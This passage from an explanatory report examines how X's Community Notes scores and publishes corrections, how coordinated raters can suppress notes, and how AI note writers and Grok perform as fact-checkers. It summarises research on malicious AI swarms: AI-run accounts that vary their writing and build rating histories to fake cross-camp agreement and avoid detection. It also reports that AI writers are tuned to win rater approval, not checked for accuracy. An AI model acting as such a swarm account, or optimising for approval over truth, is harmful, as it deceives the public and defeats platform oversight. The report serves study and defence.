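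Claims about Poland and Lithuania rest on similar evidence. Rath, in Policy Options, praises Poland's FakeHunter project for combining AI detection with human checkers to debunk falsehoods "in real time", but gives no figures on its speed or its effect on belief. Lithuanian officials told the 2026 fact-checkers' conference that their regulator had blocked more than 1,000 internet domains for breaching sanctions against Russia. That figure measures the regulator's activity, not how many people stopped seeing or believing the content.

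J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa* provides better evidence from a randomised trial with 8,947 adult Facebook users, run with the organisation Africa Check. Every two weeks for six months, participants in the treatment groups received three fact-checks on WhatsApp, as short texts or podcasts. Some could also earn money by answering quiz questions about the fact-checks.

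Participants with this incentive became better at telling true stories from false ones, including stories the fact-checks had never covered. They improved mainly by doubting false stories more, with no consistent change in their belief in true ones. Regular fact-checks can therefore teach people to recognize other falsehoods as well as correct specific ones, although people engaged much less without payment. Short texts worked at least as well as podcasts. Participants didn't start verifying claims more often or change how much news they got from social media, so they probably saw as many false stories as before.

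### Claims that a fact-check cannot settle

Fact-checkers need a claim that evidence could show to be wrong. "Data centers are ruining our towns" is an opinion, although a checker can test a figure offered in its support. "Data centers will double your bill by 2035" is a prediction. A checker can compare it with other forecasts and examine its assumptions, but can't give a final verdict before 2035.

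Facts chosen to mislead are harder to deal with than false claims. In the earlier example of a chatbot that turns a parent against a vaccine, every sentence was accurate. Checkers can supply what the speaker left out, and PolitiFact's "Half True" rating covers statements that omit important details. This verdict needs more explanation than a plain "false", because the reader has to see why the missing fact matters. Organisations also use different rating scales with no agreed way to convert between them, so a shared database can't easily combine their judgements on misleading statements.

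Some false claims go unchecked because the evidence is private or local. In the midterm study, fact-checkers covered all nine stories about statistically improbable results, which anyone could test against published counts. They covered only six of the 32 stories about people being kept from voting, which often rested on one person's account of events at a polling place. Wack, Duskin and Hodel attribute the gap to fact-checkers' understandable preference for claims that are easy to disprove. An AI system can write first-person accounts as easily as any other text, and each one could take a reporter several phone calls to investigate.

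## How does crowd fact-checking decide what to show, and can fake accounts distort it?

Professional fact-checkers can cover only a small share of what people post, so several platforms have turned to their users. In January 2021 Twitter started a pilot called Birdwatch, in which volunteers wrote short notes correcting misleading posts and rated one another's notes. It grew into X's Community Notes, and Meta and TikTok have since built versions on the same core algorithm. Which notes the public sees depends on who rates them and how the software combines the ratings.

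### From a request to a published note

Suppose an account on X shares the imaginary Household Power Institute's claim that data centers have raised power bills by 20%. Any user can request a note on the post. A volunteer, called a contributor, then writes a note with the correct figure, about 2%, and links to the grid operator's announcement.

According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), new contributors start by rating other people's notes. They gain points when a rating matches the note's eventual status, lose points when it doesn't, and can write their own notes once they have five points. This slows down anyone who opens an account just to attack one post, but it also gives contributors a reason to rate a note according to the status they expect it to receive.

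Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. During the pilot, most of them rated notes on posts they came across while using Twitter normally, so an account's followers were more likely than others to rate notes on its posts.

The public can't see a note until it passes X's tests. X then waits briefly before displaying it directly under the post. X can still remove it in response to new ratings until two weeks after the contributor wrote it, when X locks its status.

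### How the formula rewards agreement

A simple vote would favour whichever side had more raters. An early version of Birdwatch recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. If 90 supporters of one party liked a note attacking the other party, and 10 supporters of the other party disliked it, the note would pass with 90%.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement that they developed at Twitter. It predicts how each person will rate each note:

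**predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint**

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The average measures how readily contributors approve notes, and generosity measures how much more or less readily this rater does. Viewpoints can be positive or negative. The predicted rating goes up when the rater's and the note's viewpoints have the same sign, because their product is positive, and goes down when the signs differ. The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms can't account for.

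For an example, take an average of 0.17, the value that Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, report from running X's algorithm on its public data. Two raters have a generosity of zero and viewpoints of +0.8 and −0.8:

| Note on the power bill post | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Prediction for the +0.8 rater | Prediction for the −0.8 rater |
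|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the people who oppose data centers | 0.10 | +0.8 | 0.91 | −0.37 |
| Gives the correct figure and its source | 0.60 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some smaller conditions. The attacking note fails both score tests, although half of this audience loves it. The note with the correct figure passes because people on both sides approve of it. This method, called bridging, ranks notes by agreement among people who usually disagree.

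The software works only from the ratings, without being told who is on which side, and searches for the set of numbers that makes its predictions fit them best. In the example of the 90 and the 10, a strong viewpoint explains the split almost perfectly, so little approval is left to count as helpfulness. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, puts the scale at about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, with X recalculating every hour.

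Agreement across camps is evidence that a note is accurate, but doesn't guarantee it. Both sides could approve an inaccurate note if they share a false belief, and an accurate note can go unpublished if one side dislikes its conclusion. The published notes seem to be accurate on the whole. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate.

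### Why good notes wait for more ratings

A note with three enthusiastic ratings might be excellent or just lucky. To guard against luck, X's method for fitting the formula pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero, and the pull weakens as ratings come in. Laprevotte works out how strong it is. Each note in effect starts with 8.97 imaginary ratings worth nothing, so a note with k real ratings gets:

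**helpfulness = mean adjusted rating × k / (k + 8.97)**

An adjusted rating is what remains of a rating after subtracting the average, the rater's generosity and the match between viewpoints. Since helpfulness has to reach 0.40, the mean adjusted rating has to reach 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k):

| Ratings so far (k) | Mean adjusted rating needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.44 |

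Suppose the average and the raters' generosity add up to 0.30, and the viewpoints cancel out. Even if everyone votes "helpful", the mean adjusted rating is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Ten unanimous votes are therefore not enough, and the note needs two more.

A "helpful" vote can lower a note's score. For example, a note with 50 ratings averaging 0.475 scores 0.403 and passes. If someone who approves of nearly everything then votes "helpful", and that vote counts as only 0.10 after adjustment, the score falls to 0.398 and the note fails.

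Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the main conditions apart from the 0.40 mark. About a third (33.7%) would have passed with more ratings of the same quality. Among the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no further ratings from established contributors after the first day, and 69% received none after the third. These figures come from a reconstruction of X's main scoring model. X also publishes some notes through other scoring models, including one introduced in late 2025 for notes with fewer ratings.

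### What a note does to a post

Published notes greatly reduce sharing. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts on X between March and June 2023. It compared each of the 6,757 posts that received a published note with a weighted average of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. The weights were chosen so that the average matched the post's history of views, likes and reposts up to the moment the note went live. Over the next 48 hours, the posts with notes gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes and 13.5% fewer views than their comparisons.

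*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found that notes reduced reposts by 62.0%, a larger effect than Slaughter and colleagues found. The study matched posts with published notes to similar posts without them, using data on 237,677 posts over 20 months. Timing probably explains part of the difference between the two results. Chuai and colleagues looked at the first 12 hours after a note appeared, and their data ran to June 2024, by which time the effect had grown from about 25% in the first month to about 70%. People were also more likely to delete their posts once a note appeared on them.

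Neither study assigned notes at random, so posts with notes could have differed from the comparison posts in ways the researchers didn't measure. But Twitter ran a randomised test when it launched the system, and users who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts.

Most of the sharing happens before any of this can help. X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. In the data of Chuai and colleagues, a post with a published note had on average received half of its first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours. Slaughter and colleagues show what that costs:

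| Time between post and note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in reposts over the post's life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Lifetime reposts fell by an average of 11.6% across all posts with notes. This is consistent with the 46.1% average fall in reposts after a note appears if about a quarter of reposts would have come after the note. For example, if a post would have had 1,000 reposts without a note and 750 came before the note appeared, the note would cut the other 250 to about 135, for a total of 885.

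Limited coverage reduces the effect further, since only 17% of the posts in the study received a published note. If all the posts had been equally popular, notes would have removed about 2% of reposts across the whole set. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because posts with published notes tend to spread more widely. Even so, an effect this small could explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant effect on total likes or reposts.

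Sharing also doesn't capture a note's full effect. Views fell much less than reposts, so most of the later audience still saw the post, but with a correction beneath it, which may help them more than the figures suggest. But among posts that waited more than 47 hours for a note, views grew 13.6% faster after the note than in the comparison, perhaps because the note brought an old post back into circulation.

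Submitting more notes doesn't help if nobody rates them. Chopra (2025), in *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*, reports on a study of 1.76 million notes by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas. The share of English notes that X published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the number submitted grew. The most prolific English-language contributor was a bot-like account that flagged cryptocurrency scams. It submitted more than 43,000 notes, and X published 3.1% of them.

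### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a rule for publishing notes sooner without lowering the standard of evidence. It compares each new note, on eight measures, with notes that X has already published. Four measures are the weight of support and of opposition from each side of the main divide. The other four are the number of ratings from each side and from each side's most committed raters. A new note qualifies if it does at least as well as five published notes on every measure.

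The rule has three safeguards. It rejects a note if any note that X judged unhelpful did at least as well on all eight measures. It also requires a minimum amount of support, and the note must still qualify after the software adds one imaginary, strongly negative rating.

Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, using X's public records to replay the order in which ratings arrived. X had published 91,670 of them. The rule selected 105,019, including 35,945 that X never published, but missed 22,596 that X did publish. Laprevotte therefore suggests using it alongside the current system, which would raise the share of notes published from 10.7% to 14.9%.

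Laprevotte judged quality using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random, because people who find a note in their own feed tend to have a view on the subject already. These contributors rated the extra notes favourably 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 90.8% for all the notes X published. The ratings measure whether people found the notes helpful, and nobody checked whether the notes were true.

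Where both systems published the same note, the rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours, compared with an average delay of 26 hours. It would help mainly by publishing notes that otherwise never appear. The test couldn't measure how people would have rated a note after seeing it published, and about a third of the notes admitted early no longer qualified once all their ratings were in.

In Laprevotte's simulations, the rule for publishing notes earlier made it harder for a group of accounts to hide a good note but easier for them to push through a bad one. A stricter version partly fixed this weakness, but it cut the number of extra notes from 35,945 to 19,927 and the median time saved to about ten minutes.

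### Meta's version and the Oversight Board

Meta's version runs on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States. Contributors must be over 18, have an account at least six months old, and have a verified phone number or two-factor login. Meta admits them gradually and at random from a waiting list. Every note must include a link to supporting information.

Meta's system differs from X's in some details. Readers have to click a banner to see the full note, which probably means fewer of them read it. But Meta notifies people who reposted or commented on a post before the note appeared, so the correction can reach some of those who saw the post without it. X lets AI programs submit notes, but Meta doesn't plan to. In September 2025 Meta said it had published about 6% of proposed notes.

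X releases its code and data so outsiders can audit the system, which is why nearly all the research is about X. Meta says it plans to release similar data.

Before expanding Community Notes to other countries, Meta asked its Oversight Board, which it set up to review its content decisions, how to decide which countries to leave out. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, issued on March 26, 2026, neither endorses nor opposes the expansion. The Board advises Meta to keep notes out of countries in crisis or prolonged conflict. For the initial rollout, it would also leave out countries with a record of large disinformation networks or persistent obstacles to internet access, and repressive states until Meta can prove that it protects contributors' privacy. It urges caution around elections and advises Meta to wait where it can't support the local languages.

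The Board is concerned partly because the formula places viewpoints on a single scale. The software finds whichever division best explains the ratings, which may not be the one that leads to violence. Contributors in a country might differ most over a football star. Worse, two large groups that disagree about politics could share a prejudice against a minority, and the formula would count a hostile note that both liked as a success. Experts told the Board that a version with several scales is technically possible.

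The Board was also concerned about speed. It cited an analysis of five prominent accounts on X that spread falsehoods during the riots that followed the 2024 stabbings in Southport, England. Their posts drew more than 430 million views, but only one of 1,060 posts from the height of the riots received a note.

Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026), updated on June 5, says the company is "implementing in part" the Oversight Board's recommendation. Meta plans to tell the Board which criteria it uses, possibly as a risk matrix, and acknowledges the advice to address potential harms before entering a market. It did not commit to excluding any particular country. Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* points out that the opinion is not binding. Meta has also reportedly considered ending the Board's funding by 2028.

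### When raters work together

Every score in the system assumes that raters judge notes independently. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes an attempt to coordinate ratings. An account called Shadow of Ezra posted a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. A note refuting it became public about three hours after a contributor proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its helpful status. Columbia University's Tow Center found at least 20 more cases in which this channel or another one urged followers to rate notes. Notes also lose their status for ordinary reasons, so the timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the appeal worked.

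Truong and colleagues tested how much coordination the algorithm can withstand by running X's published code on simulated data, in which they knew how helpful each note really was. Their main simulations had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings spread as unevenly as on X. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes in most conditions. In a separate test where every rater judged every note, it missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes, so most of its errors with honest raters seem to come from having too few ratings per note.

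The researchers then added raters who marked down helpful notes from one side. Once these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm hid every helpful note they targeted, while notes from the other side were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, the algorithm hid at least 90% of the targeted notes even when the added raters made up as little as 5% of the total.

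To guard against bad raters, X drops people whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. This filter worked in the simulations while bad raters were rare. But when enough of them vote together, they change the outcome, and the filter then counts their ratings as correct.

X's public data listed about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5 to 20% would be roughly 58,000 to 230,000 accounts. Few operations could control that many today. But a campaign that wants to hide one note only has to influence that note's ratings, and Laprevotte's simulations suggest that a handful of established accounts may often be enough. Those simulations left out several of X's filters, so they probably overstate the danger.

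*Gaming Consensus* (2026) uses X's past data to confirm that coordinated raters can fake agreement between camps, and reports that X has deployed countermeasures. Social Media Today describes one that looks for unusual correlations between contributors' ratings and stops those ratings from helping a note qualify. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had not detected any organised manipulation of its own system, which is only mildly reassuring because the best-run manipulation is the hardest to detect.

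### AI swarms

Running thousands of believable accounts used to take a large staff. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI agents could soon do most of the work. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they say. The accounts adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

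Older networks of fake accounts revealed themselves by posting the same text at the same time, and most detection methods look for this kind of similarity. Accounts with different writing styles and daily routines are much harder to link. A swarm of them could also spend months behaving like ordinary members of a community before its operator used it.

Fake accounts can distort crowd fact-checking because combining many people's judgements cancels out their individual errors only if those errors are independent. A hundred accounts run by one operator count as a hundred opinions but add no more information than one. Bridging makes an attack harder because the votes have to appear to come from different camps. But the formula infers viewpoints only from past ratings, so a patient operator could give the accounts different rating histories.

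Schroeder and colleagues present much of this as a projection, and they give a reason to doubt that scale alone brings influence. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Fake accounts, like any other campaign, are limited by how many people see their posts. Fake raters are a partial exception because they don't need an audience of their own. They only have to change what X shows to people who already see a post.

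Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor constantly for statistically unlikely coordination, with public audits. The detectors would analyse behaviour, not the content of messages, so no central authority would have to decide what is true. They also suggest optional "AI shields" that let users label, hide or move down posts that probably come from a swarm. However, real protest movements also act in sudden bursts, and a detector that mistook one for a swarm would silence real people. Swarm operators would also adapt, so the aim is to make attacks more expensive and riskier.

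### Proving that a rater is a person

Platforms can also make it harder to get a vote, but each way of doing so requires contributors to give up some privacy.

**Rater screening** judges people by their record. X's entry points and its two-thirds filter both work this way. Truong and colleagues also suggest encouraging contributors to rate notes from all sides, which made their simulated system harder to manipulate. Screening doesn't require identity documents, but it does require a long history of each person's ratings, which can reveal their political views. The Oversight Board warns that even anonymous contributors may be at risk if somebody can identify them from their behaviour. Screening also offers little protection against AI accounts that behave well for months, since their records would look excellent.

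**Verified accounts** tie each contributor to something scarce, usually a phone number. Birdwatch's pilot required a number from a trusted American carrier. This stops casual cheating, but a well-funded operation can buy numbers. It also leaves the platform with a record linking people to their political judgements, which a government could demand. The Board therefore asks Meta to set a clear policy on police requests before entering repressive countries. People there face the greatest risk from being identified, and strict checks would drive some of them away.

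**Personhood credentials** aim to provide the benefits of verification without that link. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, confirms that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then stores a digital one on their phone. When they join Community Notes, the phone proves cryptographically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also produces a code that is always the same for that person on that platform but different on every other platform. The platform can therefore refuse a second account from the same person without learning their name, and two platforms can't compare codes to track someone.

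If each person could get only one credential, a swarm of 10,000 raters would need 10,000 people to take part, however cheap AI became. Privacy risks would remain because the issuer would still have to check who people are. A government that issues the credentials could refuse them to its critics, and people without identity papers could be shut out. Some designs check for uniqueness by scanning the face or eye, and people can't replace an eye scan if it leaks. If the software is poorly designed, the issuer and the platform might also be able to identify contributors by combining their records.

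Credentials can also be lent or sold. A propagandist could pay poor people for theirs, or a credential holder could let an AI do all the rating. Credentials would not have helped in the Telegram case if the subscribers who answered the call were real people with one account each. Only a formula that discounts one-sided votes, or software that detects people voting together, could have protected that note.

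## Can AI write the corrections?

Someone has to research and write each Community Note, and then enough people have to rate it. AI can write a note within minutes, and since September 2025 X has let AI programs submit notes alongside volunteers. X still uses human ratings to decide which notes the public sees.

### How an AI writer earns its quota

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They are reporting on their own system, since they work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which runs X and makes the chatbot Grok.

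Anyone can register an AI writer with an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and doesn't already belong to a contributor. The AI writer submits test notes, and X examines the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. A model trained on past ratings scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth. Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to submit notes for rating. None of the tests checks whether a note is true. X leaves that to the raters.

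After that, the program's daily limit depends on its recent record:

**hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes**

Suppose raters approved 18 of a program's last 100 notes, rejected 3 and have not settled the other 79. Its hit rate is 15%, which allows 200 notes a day.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Human writers have no such quota. Raters approve 10.4% of their notes and reject 9.0%, counting only notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings. An AI writer with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could submit about five notes a day. If raters reject eight of an AI writer's last ten notes with a verdict, its limit falls to two a day.

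### How the largest AI writer works

SpaceXAI's own program, the Community Writer, is the largest. It uses the same public interface and has the same limits as its competitors, and the company has released the program's code.

Suppose someone on X shares the imaginary Household Power Institute's claim about power bills. X sorts posts into four lists according to how many users have requested a note or asked Grok whether the post is true. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day and the longest about 24,000. Once the post is on a list, a model uses its text, views and author's history to predict whether it is likely to end up with a helpful note. The Community Writer skips most posts that too few people will see, because notes on them would never collect enough ratings.

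Two versions of Grok, one with extra training on past Community Notes, then research the claim separately by searching the web and X. Each either declines to write or produces up to three drafts. The scoring model from the entry test picks the best draft from each.

Other models try to filter out weak drafts. One predicts whether raters will approve a draft, and another compares the draft with 200 recent notes, 100 that succeeded and 100 that failed. If the post contains a picture or video, a further check compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages the draft cites.

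Once a note is up for rating, the program checks its ratings every minute. After as few as three ratings, it can delete a note that seems likely to fail, so that other contributors don't have to read it. The deleted note still counts against the quota.

Most posts drop out before the Community Writer submits a note. Over four weeks in June 2026, the longest list contained 682,889 posts. The prediction model kept 116,649 of them, Grok drafted notes for 76,787, and the Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981. Of those posts, 946 received a helpful note from it.

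Every stage is designed to win raters' approval. That approval may be weaker evidence of accuracy when the writer has learned what raters like, because a note can sound neutral and well sourced and still be wrong. Miller and colleagues report how raters judged the notes, but they don't report a separate check of the notes' accuracy.

### What insiders and outsiders found

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, while using 22% of all ratings. It therefore needed about a quarter as many ratings per helpful note as all other writers combined. By September 2026, there were 86% more helpful notes per day than just before AI writers started.

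The Community Writer's notes probably replaced some that others would have written. For every 100 helpful notes a day before the launch, there were 186 a year later. If the Community Writer was still producing 52% of them, it wrote about 97, and everyone else, including other AI writers, wrote about 89. Miller and colleagues point out that 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human proposal, and infer that volunteers saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. That is plausible, but some of those volunteers might otherwise have written a note.

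In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They have published with members of X's team before, but they built the AI writer themselves. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Published by X | 13.1% | 18.0% |
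| Judged unhelpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Helpfulness score, using only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

X published fewer of the AI notes, but the comparison was unfair to them. At the time, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes therefore came first and gathered more ratings, and X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest.

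*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the think tank R Street, found a much larger gap. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X published 18.0% of the 31,464 notes written by 24 AI accounts, compared with 8.9% of human notes. AI writers used 304 ratings for each published note and humans used 908, a ratio that roughly agrees with SpaceXAI's figures.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of notes. Contributors can write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but according to *Fact-check?*, X's rules never let these notes appear under the post. They made up about 18% of the human notes in R Street's data and none of the AI notes. Leaving them out raises the human rate from 8.9% to about 10.8%. The AI accounts also chose from posts that users had already flagged, while humans wrote about anything, including large numbers of cryptocurrency scams. Li and Bakker compared AI and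 human notes on the same posts, so their study is a better guide to how well AI writes, though R Street's data better show how much rating time AI notes use.

### Human ratings remain scarce

AI writers have made notes quicker to propose but not to approve. In R Street's data, notes that reached a verdict took a median of 6.0 hours if AI wrote them and 6.3 hours if people did. A note usually needs at least ten ratings before X will publish it, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer.

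R Street assumes that each rating takes a volunteer about a minute and a half. At that rate, volunteers spend 7.6 hours rating for each published AI note and 22.7 hours for each published human note. More accurate drafting can reduce the time per published note, but a program that produced ten times as many notes of the same quality would still need ten times as many ratings.

R Street estimates that if the 7,040 AI notes still waiting for enough ratings received them, X would publish about 6,200, roughly doubling the number of published AI notes. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that notes with too few ratings are as good as those with enough for a decision.

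In February 2026, X also began having people and AI write notes together. In Collaborative Notes, Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The suggestions improved the notes, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. Even so, X published these notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, largely because too few people took part. X treats each revision as a new note, which probably spreads the ratings more thinly. The main benefit was coverage, since most of these posts had no other notes.

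### Will volunteers stay?

The system fails if the people who rate notes lose interest. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that estimated how Community Notes would have developed without Grok on X. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the estimate. The estimate extended a trend from only three months of data, so anything else that changed at the time could explain part of the drop.

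The arrival of AI note writers, about six months later, caused no obvious collapse. R Street found that people wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout its study. But that figure doesn't include ratings, and ratings are what the system is short of. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) warns that the system depends on recruiting and keeping contributors and that AI could affect both. Miller and colleagues hope AI will instead encourage raters, who may enjoy seeing more of the notes they rate succeed. Monthly counts of active raters, split by how long each person has taken part, would help settle the question.

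### Shared blind spots and one dominant supplier

Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Some of the eight may have belonged to SpaceXAI, whose Community Writer runs through several accounts. X's Keith Coleman replied to the finding that people clearly value these notes.

When a few programs write most of the notes, any weakness they share affects the whole system. One such weakness is taking posts too literally. In Li and Bakker's study, people who criticised an AI note said it was unnecessary 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the post was a joke or an opinion. R Street describes a note that correctly explained where a meme character came from, under a post that was only a joke.

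Li and Bakker's program also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a weakness that matters more for automated persuasion. It had no access to watermark detectors or reverse image search, which a better program could use. Its largest advantages were on health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful.

AI writers also often cite the same news agencies and professional fact-checkers, such as Reuters, Snopes and PolitiFact, so they would lose good sources if those organisations shrank. Many may share a model, too. The Community Writer uses two versions of Grok, and even Li and Bakker's independent program used Grok for research because it could search X and analyse video. If Grok treats a false claim as true, several writers could repeat the mistake.

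An AI-drafted correction can spread a false claim before anyone approves it. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note claiming that an MSNBC clip of large protest crowds in Boston was from 2017. The clip was recent and the note was never approved, but screenshots of the note spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared.

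SpaceXAI now owns the platform, sets the quotas, maintains the formula that publishes notes, and runs the program that writes about half of them. Human raters can reject a biased note, but they can't rate a note that no one wrote, so bias in which posts the program picks would be harder to notice than bias in how the notes are worded. Outsiders could test for this with X's public data by comparing how often the Community Writer covers posts that criticise the company with how often it covers posts that praise it.

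Competing programs would also reduce the risk, but they may struggle to match the Community Writer. One of the two versions of Grok it uses was specially trained on Community Notes data, while X's terms forbid others from using its posts to train a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Many people skip the notes and ask a chatbot. On X, anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025.

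Grok's answers arrive much faster than Community Notes. *Fact-check?* sampled requests from January and February 2026 and found a median reply time of 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts ever showed a Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. Grok can also confirm that a post is accurate, which Community Notes cannot. Of the posts it rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the same sample, but X's rules kept all of them hidden.

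Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to judge 188 posts. Grok 3, a 2025 model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). The low agreement among the professionals makes this a weak test of accuracy. In an earlier comparison on 100 posts, Grok was further behind, at 54.5% against 64.0%. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated.

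The hardest cases are breaking news and altered images. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documented Grok's errors during the fighting in June 2025. When war broke out again in 2026, ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok missed some manipulated images but at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.

AI fact-checking seems to depend heavily on good evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, which is harder than choosing between true and false, and they did best when researchers supplied selected evidence. Readers often can't see what evidence Grok used. *Fact-check?* found that only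 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

An answer from Grok also reaches far fewer people than a note, which everyone who sees the post can read. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that Grok's replies usually reached small audiences. More than three quarters of the users in their sample had asked Grok only once.

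### Do AI verdicts help people judge headlines?

An early trial, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), found that verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5 did not, on average, make Americans better at telling true political headlines from false ones. Participants saw 40 headlines, half of them true. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the model identified 90% of the false headlines, but it called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about 65%, so it confirmed only 15%. A reader who followed its verdicts would have rejected most of the false headlines but also doubted much of the real news.

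Newer systems can search the web, and they do better. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let 705 Americans question a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 with live search. The researchers gave it either left-leaning or right-leaning instructions and sources. Afterward, people trusted true headlines more and false ones less, even when the chatbot's political leaning was opposed to their own. But they also followed the chatbot when its verdict was wrong, and changed their ratings when it was inconclusive. People rated each headline before and after consulting the chatbot, so some may have changed their ratings because they thought they were supposed to.

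Readers don't seem to reject a fact-check just because AI helped make it. In three experiments with 3,978 people, fact-checks still improved discernment when participants knew AI was involved (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024, *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*).

Evidence on political differences is mixed. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports experiments in two countries in which AI fact-checks worked mostly for progressives. Hegemann tested 1,450 American Republicans in September 2025 and found that AI checks and Community Notes reduced engagement with misleading posts more than checks by independent fact-checkers did. Both results can hold if conservatives respond less to AI than progressives do, but respond even less to professional fact-checkers. The AI's brand also matters. Renault and colleagues tested 1,592 Americans and found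 that AI verdicts changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies, but Democrats and Republicans reacted differently once they knew a verdict came from Grok.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

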